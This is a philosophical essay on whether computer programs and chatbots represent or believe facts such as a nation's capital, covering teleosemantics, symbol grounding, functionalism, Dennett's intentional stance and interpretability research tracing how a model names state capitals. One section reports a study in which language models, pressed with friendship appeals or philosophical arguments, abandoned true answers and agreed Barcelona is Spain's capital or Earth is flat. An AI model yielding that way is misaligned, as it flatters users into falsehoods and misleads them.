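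A defender of the database program could include the people who maintain it in the explanation. If they always edit the record when a capital moves or changes its name, the symbols stay connected to the cities, and typing errors get in only because of that connection. But the connection depends on the editors knowing what the symbols mean. Critics already suspect Fodor's theory of relying on meaning in this way. They ask why foxes would set off a pattern in the brain only because dogs do, unless the pattern already meant "dog".

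Under Fodor's theory, if nobody maintains the 1799 table, its row has no content of its own and so cannot be mistaken, even though the table misleads its users.

### Millikan: what the record's consumers need

Ruth Millikan's account starts from how other things use a representation. A beaver that senses danger splashes its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. Millikan calls the first beaver the *producer* of the signal and the others its *consumers*. Diving helped their ancestors survive when there was danger at that place and time, and otherwise it wasted energy. So the splash means "danger here and now".

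More generally, the content of a representation is the condition that has to hold for its consumers to perform their functions in what Millikan calls the Normal way, the way that explains why consumers of that kind have survived or spread. The condition has to hold only often enough for consumers to have benefited, even if that isn't most of the time. Millikan also applies the theory to signals within a single animal. A frog's visual system sends a signal to the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. That mechanism exists because it fed earlier frogs, so the signal means that frog food is present, not that there is a pattern of light on the retina.

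The theory explains what the clerk's table represents. People kept consulting such tables because their petitions reached the government, and the petitions arrived because the row matched where the government was when they were sent. The row therefore represents the present capital, not a past one or one listed in an almanac, and it is false in 1801. Petitions also needed passable roads, but the row isn't about roads, because a petitioner would have needed them whichever city it named.

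However, the consumers here are the petitioners. Inside the lookup program, the only consumer of the row is the routine that prints it, and that routine works equally well whatever the row contains. The row is a signal between people, and the program is more like the water that carries a beaver's splash than like the beaver that makes the splash or the one that responds to it.

The database program is a little more promising, because its rules also use the record. If somebody entered Paris as the capital of the United States, the rule that a capital lies in its country would produce the false conclusion that Paris is in the United States. The rule therefore seems to need accurate records to do its job, although the wrong entry "Philadelphia" would happen to produce a true conclusion. But a programmer gave the rule that job, whereas Millikan requires producers and consumers to have come to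 work together through natural selection or learning. She allows new things to take on functions from whatever produced them, so the record may still have a function derived from the programmer.

Training adjusted the chatbot's earlier and later layers together, so they could be a producer and a consumer in Millikan's sense. But pretraining kept whatever helped to predict the next token. In a chatbot trained only on text from before 1800, the state that leads to "Philadelphia" helps with that prediction just as much in 1801 as it did before. By the standard of its pretraining, the chatbot has made no mistake, even though its answer is false.

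### A record with no history

Dretske and Millikan both make content depend on the past. In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates an exact physical duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" would behave just like the original, but on a strictly historical account, his inner states would, strangely, be about nothing. Similarly, if lightning assembled a duplicate of the database program, the duplicate would print "Washington, D.C." on request, but its record would have no function and therefore no content. An ordinary copy of the program is different, because somebody makes it from the original for a purpose.

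*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses a compromise by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it as Swampman deals with his surroundings and learns from success and failure. Shea allows functions to come from learning and design as well as from evolution. His theory is therefore easier to apply to computers, though when a function comes from design, the meaning may still be borrowed.

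Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem against a popular hypothesis about neural networks. Researchers have found that the inner states of different large models tend to have similar structures, and some infer that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that this similarity doesn't establish what the states represent. Two chatbots trained on text from before 1800 would probably have similar inner states about Philadelphia, even though both would be out of date.

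### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a computer could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. He called this the *symbol grounding problem*. In his main example, retold in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of shapes they look up leads only to more strings of shapes, and nothing connects any of them to the world.

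Harnad's symbol grounding problem resembles Searle's Chinese room argument, but Searle asked whether a computer could understand, whereas Harnad asked whether its symbols could have meaning of their own. Harnad was also more hopeful, because he thought combining symbols with a neural network could solve the problem.

The database program is in much the same position as the dictionary's reader. It can get from `Washington_DC` to `United_States`, and from there to other records, but never to a city. The chatbot's inner states are somewhat different, because they are lists of numbers, or *vectors*, that training has shaped to reflect how people use words. The vectors for "Paris" and "Washington" are likely to be close together because the words appear in similar contexts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the same problem remains, because relations between vectors, like relations between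 dictionary entries, are not a connection to the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding, which Cojocariu (2026) summarises in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*. A representation can be linked to things in the world, to sensory or motor representations, to other linguistic representations, to the practices by which speakers reach common ground, or to a body of knowledge. The database program clearly has links to other representations and to a body of knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only links to things in the world, which they call *referential grounding*, would solve the grounding problem. Cojocariu agrees that this is the relevant kind, but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

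Semantic internalists would reject the demand for such links because they think an expression gets its meaning from concepts in the mind. Some defend language models by arguing that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that this view is most natural for words such as "and" and "not", which don't refer to anything in the world. It is much less natural for the name of a city.

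### Can training connect a chatbot to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models have referential grounding. They propose two conditions for it. An inner state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. The second condition is close to Dretske's and Millikan's accounts.

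They argue that text can satisfy the first condition, since most of us know about ancient cities in the same indirect way. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that if meaning is only reference, the inner representations of a model trained on text are meaningless unless something indirectly gives them reference.

The second condition is harder to meet. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that pretraining doesn't meet it. He imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions don't stand for anything. The model would presumably learn to predict the next token very well, so success at prediction doesn't require a connection to the world. In English, unlike in the artificial language, "Washington" often follows "The capital of the United States is" because of where the capital is. That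 explains the text's patterns, but it doesn't show that training rewarded the model for getting the capital right rather than for predicting the text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that pretraining might be enough in certain domains. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that keep track of the board, because this helps it predict. But a collection of old books doesn't determine which city is the capital today in the way that the moves completely determine the position on the board.

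Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later training in which people rate a chatbot's answers. In a post about their paper, which was published in final form in 2026, they argue that training for factual accuracy makes success depend on how the world is. States that lead to true answers survive this training because they carry the right information. This argument could apply to the stored record of Washington even if pretraining had already produced the correct answer, since selection can preserve a useful state as well as create one.

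Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage of training could determine whether there is meaning, when pretraining produces most of what makes the models impressive. This isn't a strong objection to a theory on which content depends on history. Dennett's drinks machine works the same way in Panama as it did in the United States, yet its inner state means something different there. On such a theory, a stage of training could also change what a state means without making the chatbot's answers much more impressive.

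More seriously, the people who rate answers can reward only what they *believe* is accurate. In 1801, raters who hadn't heard about the government's move would have rewarded "Philadelphia". So training may have selected a state for tracking either the capital or what raters think is the capital, which raises the disjunction problem again. Fodor made a similar objection to Dretske's appeal to learning. If a child learns to apply a symbol to dogs but would also have applied it to a fox during the lessons, only the teacher's intention seems to make the lesson about dogs alone. Saying that the chatbot's developers intended its answers to be true would likewise make its meaning depend on their intentions.

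Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that raters who get the capital right agree with each other, while the rest make different mistakes. A state that tracked the real capital would then earn better ratings overall than one that tracked any particular rater's opinion. This answer is plausible when raters check a variety of good sources, but not when they all consult the same outdated almanac.

Millikan's theory may even make the problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Paul Pietroski's thought experiment about creatures called kimu. A mutation makes them enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise or at red flowers, and this keeps them away from predators in the valley. Because the mutation was preserved by helping them escape predators, Millikan's theory implies that their inner state represents a place free of predators, not something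 red. If raters' approval preserved the chatbot's state, the theory may similarly imply that the state represents what raters will approve of, not where the capital is.

In a comment under Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers until their inner states guide successful behaviour. The database program raises the same difficulty. If its editors delete false records and keep true ones, the record about Washington has survived because it is accurate. A defender could say that the editors choose each record for its meaning, whereas an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights and nobody chooses what any of them stands for. But people who understand the answers still provide the ratings, so this is a difference of degree.

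Coelho Mollo and Millière think a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, because a state needs the right history whatever equipment the system has. They also deny that having a state with content means having a mind. So even if they are right about the chatbot, it could have a state that represents Washington without believing anything about Washington.

### Meaning in the sentence but not in the record

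Grindrod thinks that language models probably fail the tests for mental content, but that their sentences are meaningful anyway. He supports the second claim with Millikan's theory of language, which doesn't require a thought behind each meaningful word.

On this theory, words survive because using them benefits both speakers and hearers. People keep making statements, for instance, partly because statements give hearers true beliefs. Statements do this through a mapping between sentences and possible states of affairs, and this mapping gives each sentence its truth conditions. A particular string of letters is meaningful only if it reproduces earlier uses and the function of those uses helps to explain why somebody or something produced it again.

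The ant's trail in the sand fails this test because its shape is a coincidence. The lookup program's sentence passes because the programmer typed "Washington" knowing what people use it for. Grindrod argues that a language model's words pass too, because pretraining makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use a word in some places and not in others, including the word's function. He contrasts this with a *bigram* model, which picks each word based only on the one before. He thinks a bigram model analyzes usage too shallowly for a word's function to explain why the model prints it.

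The contrast with the bigram model seems too sharp. The bigram model prints "D.C." after "Washington" because people often wrote the two together to name the city. The word's function is therefore part of this explanation too, though a smaller part. Grindrod notes that function plays a different role in the explanation for language models than in the one for people. Still, the theory gives a clear reason to treat the chatbot's sentence differently from the ant's trail.

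*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* objects that this theory can't justify attributing mental properties to the models. The objection is right, but it doesn't contradict Grindrod, who asks only whether the models' words are meaningful and sets aside whether the models are intelligent or conscious. It does count against using his argument to support premise (3), that a system whose output has intentionality is in an intentional state. If Grindrod is right on both points, the chatbot prints a meaningful sentence about Washington although nothing inside it represents the city.

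## What a state must do to be a belief

Even if the computer's record represents Washington as the capital, so does a star on a wall map, and the map doesn't believe anything.

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) repeats an old description of a belief as the "map by which we steer", and functionalists try to explain what the steering consists of. They hold that a state is a belief because of its functional role, meaning what typically causes it and what it causes together with other states. For example, a person usually comes to believe that Washington is the capital by hearing it from a teacher or reading it in an atlas. If she also believes that Congress sits in the capital, she can conclude that Congress sits in Washington. If she wants to petition Congress, she writes "Washington" on the envelope, and if she learns that the government has moved, she gives up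 the belief.

A belief has a different role from other attitudes with the same content. In *The mind as the software of the brain*, Block (1995) gives the example of two people, one who fears that there will be a nuclear war and one who believes that there will be. The person who fears it might work for disarmament, while the person who believes it might emigrate to Australia.

The role has to include other mental states because a belief or desire alone does not determine what someone does. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block recounts Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach's objection to behaviourists, who tried to define mental states by behaviour alone. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take the one you offer only if he thinks it is ice cream, not a tube of axle grease offered as a joke. Someone who believes that Washington is the capital may say "New York" if she wants to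 mislead you.

### Mrs. T and the parrot

In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, the philosopher Stephen Stich recalls Mrs. T, who worked for his family when he was a child. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her deeply, and in her sixties she could still explain how it had affected the politics of the day. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. A few weeks before her death, when somebody asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still reply that he was assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether she herself had died.

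Mrs. T reliably gave the true answer that McKinley was assassinated, but she did not know what followed from it. When Stich asked people whether she still believed it, nearly everyone said no.

For the sake of argument, Stich assumes that the illness erased memories but left her reasoning intact. In that case, if she got back her beliefs about assassination and death, she would at once conclude from the surviving memory that McKinley was dead. A theory that identifies a belief by what it *would* do when combined with other possible states therefore implies that she never lost the belief that memory expressed. Stich concludes that, as we ordinarily understand belief, what a person believes also depends on which other beliefs they actually have.

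A functionalist can accept this by counting the connected beliefs a person actually has as part of a belief's role. But then there is no sharp line between having a belief and merely having a sentence in one's head. When Stich's eight-year-old son said that E = mc², Stich was inclined to think the boy's belief was radically different from a physicist's. A child who can name the capital but has only a vague idea of what a capital is may also be somewhere in between.

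The lookup program has a more basic limitation than Mrs. T. Even if the programmer added ten thousand rows, the program wouldn't combine the row about Washington with any of them, because none of its steps uses two rows together. The database program would be roughly comparable to Mrs. T if someone erased everything except the record about Washington and the routines that work on records. If they then restored the other records and rules, the program could draw its old conclusions again.

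The philosopher Robert Brandom describes a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may sort objects as accurately as a person does, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured, that scarlet things are red, or that something red all over isn't green. Brandom concludes that the parrot lacks the concept of red, because having a concept requires knowing what follows from applying it and what would be a reason for or against applying it.

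The parrot's squawk is directly connected to red things, in a way the database program's symbols don't seem to be. So connecting a symbol to the world isn't enough to make it part of a belief. Brandom also asks for more than most functionalists, who usually consider only what causes what. He thinks that people who make a claim commit themselves to defending it, and that others can hold them to it.

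### Five follow-up questions

A teacher who suspects that a pupil has only memorised a sentence will ask something else. The same method works on the three programs.

| Follow-up | Lookup program | Database program | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing: "Which city is the US capital?" | Apology, unless the table has this wording | Washington | Washington |
| Consequence: "Is Washington in the United States?" | Apology | Yes, using a rule | Yes |
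| Contradiction: "Isn't the capital New York?" | Apology | No, if it can check claims against its records | Usually no, but it may give in if pressed |
| Correction: "The government has moved to Denver." | Apology | No change until somebody edits the record | May use the news in this conversation, but its weights stay the same |
| Practical use: "Where should I send a petition to Congress?" | Apology | Washington, if it has a rule about where Congress sits | Washington |

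The chatbot does best overall, but it handles contradiction poorly. Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, using false claims such as "Barcelona is the capital of Spain". The models first rejected the claims. The researchers then pressured them without offering any evidence about the claims. Some of the earlier models, including Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner, accepted the claim about Barcelona after the user established that the two were friends and that friends must trust each other.

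The newer models often recognized such appeals and kept their answers. They were more vulnerable to philosophical arguments. A model might concede that its confidence only reflected statistics in its training data, apply this concession to the claim in question, and withdraw its answer. For every model tested, the researchers found some way to make it abandon its answer.

These results are less damaging than they seem. The researchers counted suspending judgment as giving in, and one failure in five attempts was enough to count, so the results don't show how often giving in happens. They also didn't put the same pressure on people. They conclude only that the answers they tested didn't behave like *core* beliefs, the deeply rooted kind that people protect even when they can't answer an argument. Most human beliefs are easier to change. If we think a friend is in Germany and someone tells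 us she has left, we normally change our minds.

A belief should change for the right kind of reason, and an appeal to friendship is a poor reason to change an answer about the capital of Spain. It is also hard to tell whether a model that gives in has changed its mind or is playing along. After agreeing that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o explained that ships recede into haze instead of dipping below the horizon. Someone who had really changed their mind might work out such consequences, but so might a novelist writing about a flat Earth.

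*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) warns against assuming that a machine either thinks at a human level or does not think at all. Without that assumption, failing a task that people can do does not prove that a model lacks the ability altogether. The warning seems right, and the database program's mixed results also suggest that thought is a matter of degree. However, passing every test might not prove much either.

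### A machine with a reply to everything

Block's enormous lookup machine would answer all five follow-ups. In his 1995 version, the programmers begin by listing everything a person could type in an hour. For each entry they write one sensible reply. Under each reply they list everything the person could type next, write a reply to each, and continue until the hour is up. A conversation is then a path down a branching tree. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers imagine how Block's Aunt Bubbles would answer. If the user asks her to explain general relativity, she might tell them to ask her nephew, who is a professor.

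Nobody could build Block's machine. A typist who pressed one of fifty keys five times a second could produce $50^{18{,}000}$ different strings in an hour, which is more than $10^{30{,}000}$. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the idea of the machine not be contradictory. He says that it would converse as well as his aunt but have "the intelligence of a juke-box", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

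Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. He objects to the machine because its way of producing answers is unintelligent, not because it differs from ours. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films but turn out to process information quite differently, and says it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they weren't intelligent after all. Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees about the machine in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the nature of its linguistic behaviour counts against it, not the nature of its inner processes.

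Block's example is about intelligence, which he distinguishes from intentionality, but it also helps with belief. Suppose the user tells the machine that the government has moved to Denver and then asks where to send a petition. The machine prints "Denver", and so seems to have revised a belief and acted on the new one. It prints this because the programmers wrote that reply with the earlier remark in mind. Each reply comes from a separate entry, so someone could change the entry about petitions without affecting any other answer about the capital.

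In the database program, by contrast, one record contributes to many answers. This is closer to a belief as functionalists define it, by what a single inner state does in many different situations. Functionalists can therefore agree with Block that his machine has no beliefs, however good its answers are. Block has doubts about functionalism, though. He imagines a body with a crowd of tiny people inside who copy the functional organisation of a human being, and thinks it might have no mind.

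The chatbot isn't a giant lookup table, but we would need evidence from inside the network, beyond its answers, to show whether one inner state underlies its replies about both petitions and capitals.

### The intentional stance

Dennett, who thinks even human meaning is derived, gives behaviour much more weight. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, one uses the laws of physics and facts about what the thing is made of. From the *design stance*, one assumes it will work as its designer intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts it will do whatever serves its goals given its beliefs.

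The intentional stance is very good at predicting what people will do. Dennett imagines Mrs. Gardner answering the phone. She asks whether the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. To predict this from the positions of particles, a physicist would need an enormous amount of information about traffic, shops and muscles.

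Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the full sense. This excludes some things that we could describe as having beliefs. We could say that a lectern thinks it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew that it would stay there, so the description doesn't help us predict its behaviour.

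A thermostat is the limiting case of a system we might credit with beliefs, perhaps about half a dozen, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on. Dennett thinks even this is too generous, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Its state is about this boiler only because the two are connected, and the same mechanism attached to other equipment could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

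Suppose engineers give the thermostat an eye to spot people shivering, an ear to hear complaints, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. They also let it choose its fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition gives its inner states more functions and makes the device harder to use for anything except heating. Dennett says there is no magic moment at which it starts to represent the world, and that people are much further along the same scale.

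On this view, the lookup program hardly counts as a believer. If we supposed that it believed Washington was the capital, we would expect it to answer "Which city is the US capital?", and we would be wrong. We would predict its behaviour better by looking at its table. The intentional stance works better on the database program, which answers many wordings and draws some conclusions. But the same records could be used for a football league, just as the thermostat's mechanism could be used for a water tank. The chatbot is the best candidate, because nobody can predict its answers by doing the arithmetic in their head, but anyone can predict them well by supposing that it believes Washington is the capital.

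In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this kind of prediction. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some were about how likely something was, and others required a decision, such as whether to take a bet on it.

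Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they used the formula

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $a_j = 1$ means that the model answers yes to question $j$, $\alpha_j$ reflects how readily it answers yes to that question, and $\beta_j$ reflects how much its answer depends on $z$. They required $\beta_j$ to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Then they estimated $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

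The strongest model was also consistent when the same choice came in different forms. For example, someone who cares only about the average result should accept a bet that wins two dollars or loses one if the chance of winning is above a third. They should also act on a warning if the chance that it is real is above a third, when missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often treated such equivalent choices differently, and many were more cautious when the question mentioned a bet.

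This is good evidence for a pattern of the kind Dennett describes, although it concerns uncertain matters rather than settled facts like the capital. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They also found that copies of the same model could reach different estimates about a case after different chains of reasoning, so it isn't obvious who the believer would be. For example, a chatbot that has just been told the capital has moved to Denver may answer "Denver", while another copy answers "Washington" in another conversation.

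### Does belief depend on who is looking?

An engineer who understands a thermostat has no need to talk about its beliefs. If belief is just a matter of which predictions are useful, it seems the thermostat could be a believer for its owner but not for the engineer. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this objection by imagining Martians who understand people as completely as engineers understand thermostats. They could predict the stock market from the movements of particles without thinking about anyone's beliefs. It would be strange if their arrival meant that, from their point of view, people had never believed anything.

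Dennett replies that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that its success is an objective fact. He also thinks the Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move on the phone. But the order would have had the same effect on the market if he had dialled differently or chosen other words. The Martians don't see what these orders have in common unless they see him as someone who wants to buy shares. Similarly, "Washington, D.C.", "It's Washington" and the same answer in French are different strings, but the user will buy the same train ticket after reading any of them.

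Dennett accepts that the pattern sometimes breaks down. A man in a bar once telephoned a biologist Dennett knew, asked whether rabbits were birds, and said "Damn!" when the answer was no, because he had a bet on it. It is hard to say whether he had really believed that rabbits were birds. Dennett thinks that when people contradict themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. If so, it is an objective fact that there is none. A chatbot that first says Madrid is the capital of Spain and later agrees that it is Barcelona could be another such case.

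Dennett's reply shows that the pattern doesn't depend on the observer, but not that the pattern is enough for belief. Block's machine would show it too. Dennett could answer that no real machine works like that, because it would have to store far too many replies. He thinks the brain avoids a similar problem by using compact, general principles for representing the world, and a real system with equally flexible behaviour would presumably need something like them. This is a good reason to think the chatbot isn't Block's machine. But if belief simply *is* predictability from the intentional stance, the definition should also hold for machines that nobody could build, and it seems to give the wrong answer for Block's.

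### Beliefs as recipes for success

Success semantics explains the content of a belief by what would make actions based on it succeed. Nye and Yoldas (2021), in *Artificial Moral Patients*, take the theory from the philosopher J. T. Whyte. Its central principle is roughly

$$B \text{ represents that } P \iff \begin{array}{l} B \text{ tends to combine with the system's goals to} \\ \text{produce actions that would achieve them if } P \end{array}$$

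In their example, a state of Mary's brain represents that there is a desk in her room. If she wants exactly one desk, this state leads her to turn down a friend's offer of another, which gets her what she wants if there is already a desk in the room. Similarly, the belief that Washington is the capital leads someone who wants to petition Congress to write to Washington, which succeeds if the government is there. Actions usually depend on several beliefs, so Whyte starts with sets of beliefs. The content of a single belief is then what the success conditions of all the sets that include it have in common.

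The principle explains representation in terms of goals, so the theory also has to explain goals. It explains most of them by reversing the principle. A state is a goal of bringing something about if, together with the system's representations, it tends to produce actions that would bring that thing about if the representations were accurate. To avoid circularity, Whyte adds *basic* goals, such as the desire to taste cherries, which he can identify without mentioning representations. Tasting cherries removes the desire and makes the person more likely to repeat whatever led to the taste when the desire returns. A blow to the stomach might also remove the desire, but it wouldn't make the person more likely to repeat whatever led to the blow.

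The lookup and database programs have no states like this. The row about Washington helps print an answer whether or not anything in the program wants the answer to be true. The chatbot's training rewarded good answers, but if its weights no longer change, giving a good answer today doesn't make it more likely to give a similar one tomorrow. Taken strictly, the theory therefore implies that the chatbot has no basic goals for its beliefs to serve. This may be too strict, because a person who could no longer learn from rewards would presumably still want to taste cherries.

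Nye and Yoldas add that a system with real intentional states must be *systematically flexible*, meaning that its representations and goals must work together with a wide variety of others. In their example, a human chess player's idea of moving a piece draws on an understanding of movement that she also uses to rearrange furniture. A chess program's states do nothing outside chess, so Nye and Yoldas think we call them representations of pieces only because we built the program to play chess. The database program's records are similarly confined to geography. A chatbot can use the fact about Washington to plan a holiday, write a quiz or correct a history essay, which is much closer to the flexibility they have in mind.

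They argue that we can owe it to something not to harm it only if it has mental states such as experiences, motivations and beliefs, and that only systematically flexible systems have these. In 2021 they thought it extremely unlikely that any existing AI system met this condition, and they urged people not to create one yet, since we already treat animals so badly.

### From answers to beliefs

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that most of this theorising starts in the wrong place. They begin with a simple observation. If you ask ChatGPT what the capital of France is, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. They then add some links between mental states that we rely on every day:

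1. Anything that reliably gives correct answers to a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
2. Anything that knows something also believes it.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs about capitals. They then argue from answering to acting, and from acting to having intentions and goals, and conclude that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours. They deliberately leave consciousness out of the argument.

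They insist that this isn't functionalism, because they take giving answers to be strong evidence of knowledge, not what knowledge consists in. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, and our case isn't weakened by the fact that an innocent man could stand there with a knife. In the same way, they say, Block's machine shows that good answers could mislead us, which we already knew.

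Cappelen and Dever also discuss an imaginary sceptic, Adam, who agrees that the chatbot Claude has answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the answer. They reply that school tests make sense only if correct answers are a sign of knowledge. They add that if Claude doesn't know the capital, its success looks like an unexplained fluke.

Yet there are other explanations for correct answers. The lookup program's correct answers aren't a fluke either, because the programmer knew the capitals and typed them in. The people who wrote the chatbot's training text also knew them, and training made the chatbot likely to continue a sentence as they would. Adam can therefore explain why the answers are right, though this doesn't prove that the chatbot lacks knowledge, since people also learn capitals from others.

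Others could accept the links but deny that ChatGPT answered the question about Paris. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have the intentions that meaningful speech requires. If they are right, and answering a question takes intentions, as Cappelen and Dever say, then ChatGPT never answered. Cappelen and Dever would reply that we can be more confident that it answered than that any theory about intentions is true.

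They are confident because they think people are extremely good at detecting minds. We rarely mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine, and they would put our accuracy at well over 99 percent. They say that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled people only briefly, whereas people have talked to language models at great length and still treat them as understanding.

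Cappelen and Dever raise the most serious worry about this themselves, in a note. Perhaps our skill is in recognising people and other animals, and we get the right answer about minds only because these creatures have them. In that case, we can learn little from our record about whether a machine has a mind or only appears to. They answer that we readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. But a story's author has usually decided that those creatures can think, so readers aren't detecting minds.

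Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long, sensible conversation was a person. Our ability to detect minds may therefore be like Dennett's coin detector, which works on quarters in the United States. That success doesn't show that it could distinguish quarters from quarter-balboas in Panama. Engineers trained the chatbot on the writing of people with beliefs, so we should expect its conversation to show many of the usual signs of belief whether or not it has beliefs.

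## How a language model produces the name of a capital

Block's machine, which stores a written reply to everything a user could type, would name capitals as well as any chatbot. To find out whether the chatbot differs from it, we have to look at what the chatbot's network does between the question and the answer.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of the United States is". Attention brings information from the earlier words into the list of numbers for "is", so this list can reflect that the sentence is about a capital and the United States. In every layer, a second component called a multi-layer perceptron then processes each list separately (Goldstein and Levinstein, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2026). The final list for "is" determines the probabilities for the next token. Lin stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that a separate rule then picks the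 token. The rule may always pick the most likely token or may pick partly at random, so a single odd answer could be due to chance.

Researchers call the numbers in these lists *activations*. They are different for every text, whereas the weights stay the same once training ends.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". A person would probably work out first that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. But the model could have memorised a similar sentence and given the same answer.

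The neurons of such a network are hard to interpret because many of them seem to do several unrelated jobs. One suspected reason is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. The team therefore trained a second network to imitate the perceptron layers of the first. This *replacement model* has 30 million units, called *features*, and only a few are active at a time.

The researchers looked at passages that activate a feature to find out what it stands for. One feature is active on the word "capitals", in questions about the capitals of states, and in a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong. Several others are active in passages about various things in Texas but aren't specific to Dallas or Austin. The researchers sorted similar features by hand into labeled groups, such as "Texas". They then drew a graph showing which groups strengthened which others as the model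 produced "Austin".

According to the graph, the Dallas group activated the Texas group, with some help from features for "state". Features for "capital" activated another group, which makes the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas group and this name-a-capital group made "Austin" likely. Another link ran from Dallas to "Austin" without going through Texas, so the model seems to have partly worked out the answer and partly remembered it.

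The graph describes the replacement model, and Haiku might work differently, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions by changing activations in Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group became less active, the name-a-capital group hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the name-a-capital group, Haiku continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

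Then they replaced Texas. The same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" makes Haiku print "Sacramento", and it activates a group of features for California. The researchers went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas group and switched on the California group. The text still mentioned Dallas, but Haiku now continued it with "Sacramento". They repeated this with four other places, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the results:

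| Group that replaced Texas | City in the sentence it came from | Strength of the new group | Likeliest answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Austin | 98% |
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

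The three groups that don't stand for American states had to be much stronger to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these groups fit less naturally into the mechanism that the Dallas sentence activates.

This experiment would be impossible on Block's machine, which stores its reply to the Dallas question as one finished entry. The only way to make it answer "Sacramento" would be to overwrite that entry. In Haiku, the researchers changed an intermediate step, and the network's existing connection between California and Sacramento produced the new answer. The database program would behave similarly if it stored Dallas's state in one record and each state's capital in another. Haiku's direct link from Dallas to "Austin" is more like a row in the lookup program. Haiku appears to use both methods at once.

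The researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the texts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in these they think they found a small fraction of what was happening in the model. Wherever the replacement model fails to match the original, the graph contains an "error node" that nobody can interpret. The researchers also sort features into groups partly by judgment. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence but not why the model moved it there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a way to include attention in the graphs.

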